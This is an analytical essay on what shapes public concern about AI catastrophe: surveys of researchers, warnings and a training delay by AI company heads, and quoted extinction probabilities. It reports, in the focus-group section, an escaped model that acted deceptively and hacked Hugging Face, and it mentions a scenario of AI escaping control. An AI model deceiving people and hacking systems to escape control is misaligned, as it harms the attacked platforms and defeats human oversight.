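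AI experts disagree about the nature of AI systems as well as the degree of risk. Field found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks. Some regard AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and they tend to want AGI sooner. Others expect future systems to act as agents with drives of their own, and they tend to favour caution. By contrast, climate scientists who accept the 97% figure may argue about how fast the planet is warming, but they broadly agree on what is happening and why.

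The size of any consensus also depends on who counts as an expert. Nearly all the safety researchers in the survey rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards it. Many experts knew little about AI safety research. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism.

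The correlation gives some reason to survey only people who know the safety literature, but it is weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read that literature. Surveying only safety researchers would produce an impressive consensus partly because worried people choose that career. Including everyone in machine learning would count many people who have never studied the question. Climate researchers also have to decide whom to include, but the groups they choose between disagree less.

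Field's sample is too small and self-selected to provide a figure for the wider field. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed replied. Among everyone he contacted, the share who agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks could be anywhere from 8%, if all the non-respondents disagree, to 98%, if they all agree. The true share is surely nearer the middle, but the usual margin of error of about 8 points doesn't account for non-response. The sample also included no more than about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

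Field randomly assigned experts to read one of the four passages. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Stuart Russell's passage most favourably. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so it could have detected only a large difference between passages.

A consensus cue can also work only if people underestimate how many experts agree, and with AI they may not. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked people what share of the public thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, about twice the 9% who thought so. People may also overestimate how alarmed experts are, especially if they have seen several open letters but no survey of the field.

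If people think that half of AI experts want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe, learning that 77% do could raise their estimate substantially. If they already think that 75% do, the cue should barely change their estimate, and if they think that 90% do, it should lower it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also reports large gaps between experts and the public over jobs and the economy. Where experts are less worried than the public, an accurate report of their views would be more likely to calm people than to alarm them.

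## Warnings from the heads of AI companies

A company head who warns of catastrophe has more money at stake than a professor who gives the same warning. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call and that Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously.

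When the head of an AI company warns that AI is dangerous, listeners may conclude that the warning is sincere, because someone who profits from AI would not otherwise make it. They may also conclude that profit is the motive for the warning.

### Why the warnings might be strong evidence

The argument for believing company heads has three premises:

1. They know more than outsiders about what their systems can do.
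2. Calling those systems dangerous harms their companies.
3. People rarely harm their own interests by saying something they don't believe.

If all three are true, the warnings are sincere and well informed, and therefore strong evidence of danger.

Company heads see unreleased models and internal test results. By 2026 there were also signs that public fear was bad for business. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes AI laboratories in a panic about public hostility, with a worst case in which both parties rush to slow or stop AI before the November election. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that frightening talk could lead voters to demand regulation. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blames Americans' low trust in AI for helping China pull ahead in innovation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, complains that Anthropic's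 work on risk has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning that it tries to bend regulation to its advantage.

The weakest premise is that the warnings harm the companies. The warnings may put off some customers but still benefit the companies overall by attracting staff, investors and the attention of lawmakers. A reputation for taking danger seriously evidently has some value. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly.

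Even a sincere company head could be badly wrong about the risk. People who run AI companies learn a lot about current models, but nobody has experience of AI causing human extinction.

### Why they might be weak evidence

The argument for discounting the warnings also has three premises:

1. Frightening warnings benefit AI companies.
2. The benefits outweigh the costs.
3. A company head would therefore give the warning whether or not he believed it.

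If so, he resembles the alarmist whose warnings should barely change a listener's belief.

Critics say these warnings benefit AI companies in three ways, one of which is advertising. When the 2023 statement on extinction appeared, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight. On this view, customers who hear that a system might end civilisation will assume that it can also handle routine work such as accounting.

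It is doubtful that these warnings work as advertising. Fast Company Middle East asks whether the companies' marketers are letting "fear and doom define their brands". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, ranks AI tenth-highest in average distrust among 198 product categories in the United States. But fear could repel consumers while attracting investors, who may care more about how powerful the technology is than how much people like it.

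Another possible benefit is regulation that favours established companies. If safety testing costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.5% of it on testing, while one with $100 million spends half. A pause could also help an incumbent. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars already coming in to have its competitors stop.

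Whether this argument works depends on the details of the rules. A licence required for every developer would burden small companies most, while limits on only the most advanced models would mainly restrict the leading companies. Amodei has proposed requiring frontier AI companies, including Anthropic and its largest rivals, to give outside evaluators employee-like access. An incumbent might still prefer that to stricter rules or a ban.

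Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that the warnings also benefit AI companies by distracting from current harms. He compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who, from 1953, responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives instead talk about future dangers, he argues, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only AI's makers can control it. He points out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

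That sequence does not show that the warnings caused the change, because ordinary lobbying about costs and competitiveness could also have caused it. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign in their experiments that headlines about extinction distract readers from present harms, but Kayser-Bril is mainly concerned with politicians, whom they did not test. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics in 2023 that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them.

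The weakest premise in this argument is that company heads would give the same warning if they thought AI was safe. People can benefit from saying something and still mean it, just as dentists profit from finding cavities that are mostly real. If warnings benefited companies regardless of what their leaders believed, one would expect all leading developers to issue them, yet no leader from Meta signed the 2023 statement. Even Rushkoff, who called the warnings a bluff, told Popular Science that most of the signatories "mean well".

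Behaviour and past errors are better evidence for the sceptics than motive alone. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 stopped work on new models. That looks hypocritical, although someone who expects less careful rivals to continue could sincerely want everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* points out that some of the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint. Such false alarms are a good reason to give later warnings less weight, whatever the motive.

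### Experiments on arguing against one's own interest

Psychologists have tested whether audiences are more persuaded by people who argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) showed participants a newspaper interview with a criminal called Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. He argued for more lenient courts in one version and stricter courts in another. Other participants read the same opinions from a respected public official.

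Napolitano was about as persuasive as the official when he asked for stricter courts, but he persuaded nobody when he asked for leniency, and opinion moved slightly against it. The official's versions show that the case for strict courts was not simply the better argument.

Later experiments found something similar in politics. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) tested corrections of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. Corrections from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform, tended to work best among both Democrats and Republicans. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) found that statements affirming the scientific consensus were most persuasive when Republicans made them.

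The political experiments mix two influences on Republican readers, since the speaker argues against his party's interest but is also a fellow Republican. A company head who warns of catastrophe shares no such identity with most of his audience. Wood's review also described several experiments in which speakers who took surprising positions were no more persuasive than others.

The speakers in all these experiments had obvious interests, such as a criminal's interest in lenient courts, but people disagree about whether Altman gains or loses by frightening people. Those who think he loses should respond to him as they would to Napolitano asking for stricter courts, and those who think he gains, as they would to Napolitano asking for leniency. If an audience is evenly divided, these reactions could cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero even though the warning changed many minds. An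 experiment on company heads therefore needs to ask people whether they think a warning helps or hurts the company, preferably a few days before they read one.

### The Engagious focus groups

The firm Engagious came closest to testing company heads' warnings when it played two scripts to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script, played on 28 and 29 July 2026, included warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second, played on 13 and 20 August, told of an escaped OpenAI model instead and was more persuasive.

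Most participants had not heard of the incident, in which the model acted deceptively and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, among others, and many were horrified to learn of it. Engagious says they no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

An incident has an advantage over a warning because listeners who accept that a hack happened can't dismiss it by doubting Altman's motives, as they can his prediction. A hack also counters the objection that catastrophic AI is just fiction.

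But other changes to the script may also have helped. Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Participants were not randomly assigned, people in focus groups influence one another, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their scores.

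Even if done perfectly, this comparison would show only that the incident persuades better than the warnings. The warnings might still help a little, or help a lot when they follow the incident. Testing this would take four scripts: one with the warnings, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. Naming the three men separately would also show whether conservatives rejected all of them or just one.

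General distrust of AI companies doesn't readily explain the conservatives' reaction. In Laughlin's report, average net trust in leading AI brands (the share who trusted them minus the share who distrusted them) was 18.8 points among Republicans and 10.9 among Democrats in spring 2026. Perhaps people who are comfortable with AI products find it harder to believe those products could be catastrophic, whoever gives the warning.

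In the first round, Engagious also found that participants supported its six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaign for those policies may therefore have little need for warnings from company heads.

### Distrust of companies and belief in warnings

Americans rate AI companies poorly, but the polls measure different kinds of trust. The table combines Laughlin's report, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck by the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

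| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Leaders of AI companies | 24% | 74% |
| Morning Consult, May | Leaders of AI companies | 12% | 28% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | Leaders' claim that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone | 36% | 56% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | Leaders' claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses | 26% | 67% |

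Morning Consult's figures for both trust and distrust are low because people chose from long lists of statements about AI companies. Only 12% chose the statement that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% chose the one saying that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% chose neither, so the 12% figure does not mean that the other 88% consider the leaders dishonest.

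Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people about statements from "leaders in government and the technology industry", so its results cover politicians as well as company heads. Net trust, the share who trust a claim minus the share who distrust it, was −20 points for the claim of shared gains and −41 for the denial of job losses. The leaders were the same in both questions, so the 21-point gap must come from the claims. Many respondents presumably already expected job losses and distrusted anyone who denied them.

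People who distrust these leaders' reassurances may still reasonably take their warnings seriously. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. She also thinks company heads would warn the public 20% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if there were no danger, and would otherwise reassure the public. A reassurance should lower her estimate only to 8.6%, because she expected one whether or not AI is dangerous. A warning should raise it to about 31%.

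Some Americans may be surprised when AI companies warn about risk, because they expect the companies to play it down. In Laughlin's report, 33% agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. However, people who think company heads will say anything for money have no reason to believe either warnings or reassurances. Blue Rose Research did not ask about warnings, so its results don't show which of these two kinds of distrust people have.

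*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September 2026 *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which only 26% thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's.

Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll supports only the weaker conclusion that the cynical explanation is a minority view. Some of the other 74% may have been unsure, and people who think the leaders are sincere may still think they are wrong. The poll also doesn't show where people's fears came from, which could have been the news, scientists or films.

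Quinnipiac's results show that people can fear AI without trusting the heads of AI companies. In the same poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in them, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have been both distrustful and concerned.

People who think the heads of AI companies are sincere but reckless could believe their warnings and trust the companies less because of them. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. A researcher who measured only trust in the company would miss the warning's effect on concern, and might even conclude that the warning had failed.

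Company heads may also reach people who pay little attention to campaigners. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 17% of adults were content for companies to develop expert-level AI under current conditions, and they were more likely than others to get information about AI from AI companies. A warning from Altman could therefore have a small effect on the average American and a larger one on the people most in favour of rapid development.

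### What makes a signal costly

Company heads accused of empty talk can respond by giving something up. Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who holds a belief would take it but someone pretending to hold it would not. A real sacrifice can still fail this test if it is so small that someone pretending would make it too.

Let b be what a company gains from appearing sincere, c the cost of the action, and v the value that a company worried about catastrophe places on the extra safety. A worried company acts if b + v is greater than c. A company that isn't worried gains no v, so it acts only if b is greater than c. The action therefore separates the two when

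b < c < b + v

Suppose appearing sincere is worth $300 million to any AI company, and the extra safety from an action is worth another $500 million to a company that is worried about the risk. The action then shows that a company is worried only if it costs between $300 million and $800 million. If it cost less, an unworried company would take it too, and if it cost more, even a worried company wouldn't.

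On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several actions as "a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants governments to adopt. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment (making the system follow human intentions and values). It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

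According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On this reasoning, a delay of that length could use up much of a company's lead.

Critics thought the slowdown would be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress.

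Häggström (2026) criticizes Amodei more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models, in which case waiting 14 days per generation would delay the escape by 84 days. He objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but won't adopt them alone.

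These criticisms are mostly about how much the actions improve safety, but a signal's strength depends on how much the company gives up by taking them. A delay that postpones danger by three days could still lose Anthropic a large contract, while Anthropic might give up almost nothing to take an action that greatly improved safety.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only on 19 November, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. This is some evidence that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. But the rise may have had other causes, such as the rumours that weekend, which Nolan mentions, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the company was comfortably ahead.

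Part of the delay could also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Better security makes it harder for competitors to steal a model that is expensive to train, so even a company that doesn't fear catastrophe might wait six weeks to improve its security. In the inequality, this benefit lowers the net cost of the delay for both kinds of company, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Outsiders also can't easily check what the company would have done otherwise. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replies that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. A third points to the transfer of researchers to safety work as a further sacrifice. The transfer may be the better signal, since it lasts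 longer than six weeks and other employees can see whether it happens.

The actions a company declines to take are also informative. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which later raised $81 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. This mixed record is hard to explain if the company's concern is pure marketing, but it also suggests that there is a limit to what the company will give up because of that concern.

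Resigning is a clearer sacrifice than postponing a training run, because an employee who leaves gives up a salary and has no product to promote. Axios reports that the posts of the employee who left Anthropic in September drew 142 million views on X, although he was junior and had worked there for only four months. Credibility depends on both sacrifice and inside knowledge. He had given up more, relative to his means, than Amodei later did, but he had seen far less of the company. The view count measures the reach of his warning, not whether it convinced anyone.

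### Words compared with costly action

No published experiment appears to have compared a company head's warning about AI with the same warning backed by a sacrifice. Research on climate researchers' credibility suggests that the sacrifice could matter. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) found that people considered researchers more credible, and were more willing to follow their advice on saving energy, when the researchers used little energy themselves.

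*Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Kraft-Todd et al., 2018) examined a campaign for solar panels in 58 American towns. Local organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than organisers who had not. Organisers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may simply have been keener and therefore better recruiters. However, follow-up experiments with random assignment also found that installing panels made an organiser more persuasive, because it convinced people that the organiser believed in the panels.

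In both cases the speaker did what he was asking others to do. Amodei asks for an industry-wide slowdown and has slowed one part of his own company's work, which people might see as either a good example or a token gesture. Researchers could test how people see it by randomly assigning them to read one of four true accounts.

| What people read about Amodei | What the group would show |
|---|---|
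| His warning, with a neutral fact about Anthropic | The effect of words alone |
| His warning and the six-week delay | Whether action adds to words |
| The same, with the estimate that the delay postpones danger by 2 to 3 days | Whether people discount an action that achieves little |
| The same as the second account, with the 15.9% rise in the share price | Whether people discount an action that seems to cost nothing |

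The neutral fact in the first account would keep the two accounts about the same length. Participants would rate their concern about catastrophe, then say how sincere Amodei seemed and whether they thought the warning had helped or harmed his company. If the delay made him seem more sincere without raising concern, doubts about his honesty probably had not kept people from being more concerned.

Many participants would start the test with few fixed opinions. In Morning Consult's spring 2026 polling, about three quarters of Americans had no view on whether to trust Anthropic, although its stock market listing has since made it better known.

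## Quoting researchers' probabilities of catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that panic broke out online that week as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely make such estimates.

Unlike a bare warning, a probability of catastrophe gives people a figure to compare with their own estimate, so it can either raise or lower their concern. Hubinger's figure would alarm someone who had thought the danger negligible, but it might reassure someone who had thought extinction as likely as not.

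### Anchoring and learning

People's estimates can shift toward a number they have just seen, even when it carries no information, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They spun it in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65.

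Learning from an expert looks similar but has a better justification. A researcher's estimate may contain information that a listener lacks, so it makes sense for the listener to move towards it. Psychologists measure the movement by the weight on advice, w, which is the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the quoted one that the person moves:

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × quoted estimate

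The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the quoted figure and 1 for someone who adopts it. A person who moves from 20% to 15.5% after hearing "5%" has covered 4.5 of the 15 points, which gives a weight of 0.3. The measure becomes erratic when a person's initial estimate is close to the quoted figure. For example, a person who moves from 4% to 6% after hearing "5%" has a weight of 2.

The weight shows how far people moved, but not why. Tversky and Kahneman's two groups saw a wheel of fortune land on numbers 55 points apart and gave estimates 20 points apart, so the wheel's number had a weight of about 0.36 (20/55). When people answer factual questions and then hear another person's answer, the average weight on that answer is often around 0.3. A weight of 0.3 for an AI researcher's figure would therefore not show that anyone had deferred to the researcher, since a number from a wheel of fortune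 can have as much weight. To detect learning, an experiment has to show that the same number moves people further when it comes from someone who might know.

### Where the 5% comes from

The figure that journalists and campaigners quote most often comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. All had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

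| Cause named in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Almost everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. The median researcher put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5%, and the mean estimate was 9%.

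Researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked about AI advances in general, by 3.2 percentage points on average, or about 2.7 standard errors. The medians differed in the same way in 2022. These answers are not quite consistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. One campaigner could therefore quote 5% and another 10%, and both would be reporting the same survey correctly.

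The mean is about three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reexamined the answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A newspaper that reports "researchers think there's a 5% chance" presents the median of these widely varying answers as a shared belief.

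Such a headline also tends to leave out disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

The figure is also getting old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ lists the results as forthcoming, and Kauk still used the 2023 answers as his benchmark in November 2026.

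### Objections to the survey

Several researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required him to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The broader question about long-run effects includes this assumption, but the three wordings of the extinction question, which produced similar medians, do not.

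Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He complains that it invites speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. But the one question wording that specifies a mechanism, loss of control, drew the highest probability estimates, so more detail might not have produced lower ones.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Grace replies that the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when asked about extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability, 5%, as everyone else, which is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did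 not produce the figure.

It is weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who stay away because they dislike the subject. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions might explain something like 10% of refusals. Suppose that all those people would have answered 0%. They make up 10% of the 85% who did not respond, or 8.5% of everyone contacted. If the remaining non-respondents resemble the respondents, the median for the whole group lies at this point in the respondents' answers:

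(0.50 − 0.085) / 0.915 ≈ 0.45

According to the FAQ, the answer at the 45th percentile is still 5%. Avoidance on this scale would therefore not change the median, but it would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 14.8%.

Scientific American also reports suspicion of AI Impacts because it has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money is used to pay respondents to reduce bias in the results.

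The strongest objection is that AI researchers can't forecast the risk of catastrophe. Dietterich doubts that many respondents analyze the risk carefully, and Grace and colleagues concede much of the point. Their respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. If experts' answers move by 69 years when the question changes slightly, they are unlikely to know whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 1%.

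Grace defends the survey more modestly, arguing that even unreliable guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. But anyone who relies on this defence need only say that many researchers see a real chance of disaster, and quoting a number would add precision that the survey can't support.

### What researchers say they worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London criticise AI Impacts, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, for treating researchers as forecasters and for a framing that leaves no room for other concerns. In June and July 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three per answer.

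| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". She was the main coder and read thousands of the replies, so her impression that researchers mostly have nearer problems in mind deserves some weight. But the survey question asked for a single worry, and researchers will usually name a harm they think almost certain over a catastrophe they think merely possible. A researcher who is sure that AI will spread misinformation and gives extinction a 5% chance could write "misinformation". The same researcher would count towards the 5% median in the other survey and among the unconcerned in Karanam's.

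The AI Impacts respondents had much the same priorities when they rated 11 possible problems. They were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. People can be optimistic about AI and still fear extinction. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

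The London survey also has a problem with low participation. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are about 4% of those invited.

A hurried reader of headlines could also easily mistake "3% of researchers", which is a share of people, for a probability like "a 5% chance", and conclude that the newer survey had found a slightly lower risk.

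### Figures from individuals and from chatbots

Someone who wants a more striking number can quote an individual. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects the figures attributed to well-known people, including these:

| Person | Quoted probability |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
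| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same line of research, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so scientific standing is no basis for choosing which of them to quote.

The figures also refer to different outcomes. Axios reports that Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Hinton's estimate was for human extinction, and Hubinger's was for extinction within ten years. A table like the one above puts all such estimates under one heading, as does a newspaper that calls each of them "p(doom)".

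On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which AI accounted for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

People can now also get a figure from a chatbot. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. About a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written. Kauk warns that the models' answers may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. They also create a pretreatment problem for experimenters, because some people in a control group will already have got a figure of about 10% from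 a chatbot.

### How a quoted 5% might change public opinion

The effect of quoting a probability to the public depends on what people already believed. In June 2023, Elsey and Moss asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They estimate that the most common answer was around 1% and that 13% of adults saw no chance. But the median was 15% and the mean 26%, because many people gave much higher figures. The typical American therefore gave a higher probability than the typical AI researcher.

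Suppose that everyone gives a quoted figure a weight of 0.3. For the researchers' median of 5%, the formula becomes

new estimate = 0.7 × own estimate + 1.5 percentage points

The table applies the same weight to three other figures: the median estimate of 0.38% that a group of skilled forecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100, the mean of 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey, and Amodei's 25%.

| Estimate before | After hearing 0.38% | After hearing 5% | After hearing 16.2% | After hearing 25% |
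|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (most common answer) | 0.8% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| 15% (public median) | 10.6% | 12.0% | 15.4% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 35.1% | 36.5% | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| 26% (public mean) | 18.3% | 19.7% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Quoting the researchers' median would lower the public's average estimate from 26% to 19.7%. Even quoting Amodei's figure would lower the average slightly, although more than half the public would revise their estimates upwards and the median would rise from 15% to 18%. An experiment that reported only the average could miss that most people had become more pessimistic.

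The average estimate could also fall while the number of worried people rises. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger explains that ratios matter when multiplying a probability by the size of the damage, and percentage points matter when trying to keep a risk below some limit. If hearing the 5% figure moves one person's estimate from 1% to 2.2% and another's from 50% to 36.5%, the first person's expected loss more than doubles, while the second person's estimate drops much further in points but remains very high. If people start to worry at about 2%, the figure would worry the first person without reassuring the second.

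No survey has confirmed this model's predictions here. The two groups also answered different questions. The public estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while most of the researchers' questions had no deadline and all included disempowerment as well as extinction. This difference probably doesn't explain why the public's figure is higher, because the researchers' questions covered more outcomes and their median was 5% even with a 100-year limit.

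The assumption that everyone uses the same weight matters fairly little, because "5%" can raise an estimate by at most five points but can lower a high one by much more. Suppose 30% of people start with an average estimate of 1%. The rest must then average about 37% for the overall mean to be 26%. If the low group uses a weight of 0.3, this raises the overall mean by 0.36 points. A weight of 0.02 in the high group would more than cancel that rise, so the mean would increase only if people with high estimates ignored the figure almost completely.

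They might do so, since people generally give less weight to advice when they feel sure of their own view. Few people seem sure about AI extinction. Kestin and Soares found that even in the self-selected audience at Harvard, only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimates before the event. That share rose to 28% afterwards, so people who have just heard a detailed case may be less influenced by a quoted probability.

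People who have already argued about the subject at length are at the other extreme. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that brought together specialists in global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was the 0.38% in the table. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, despite cash incentives for persuading others.

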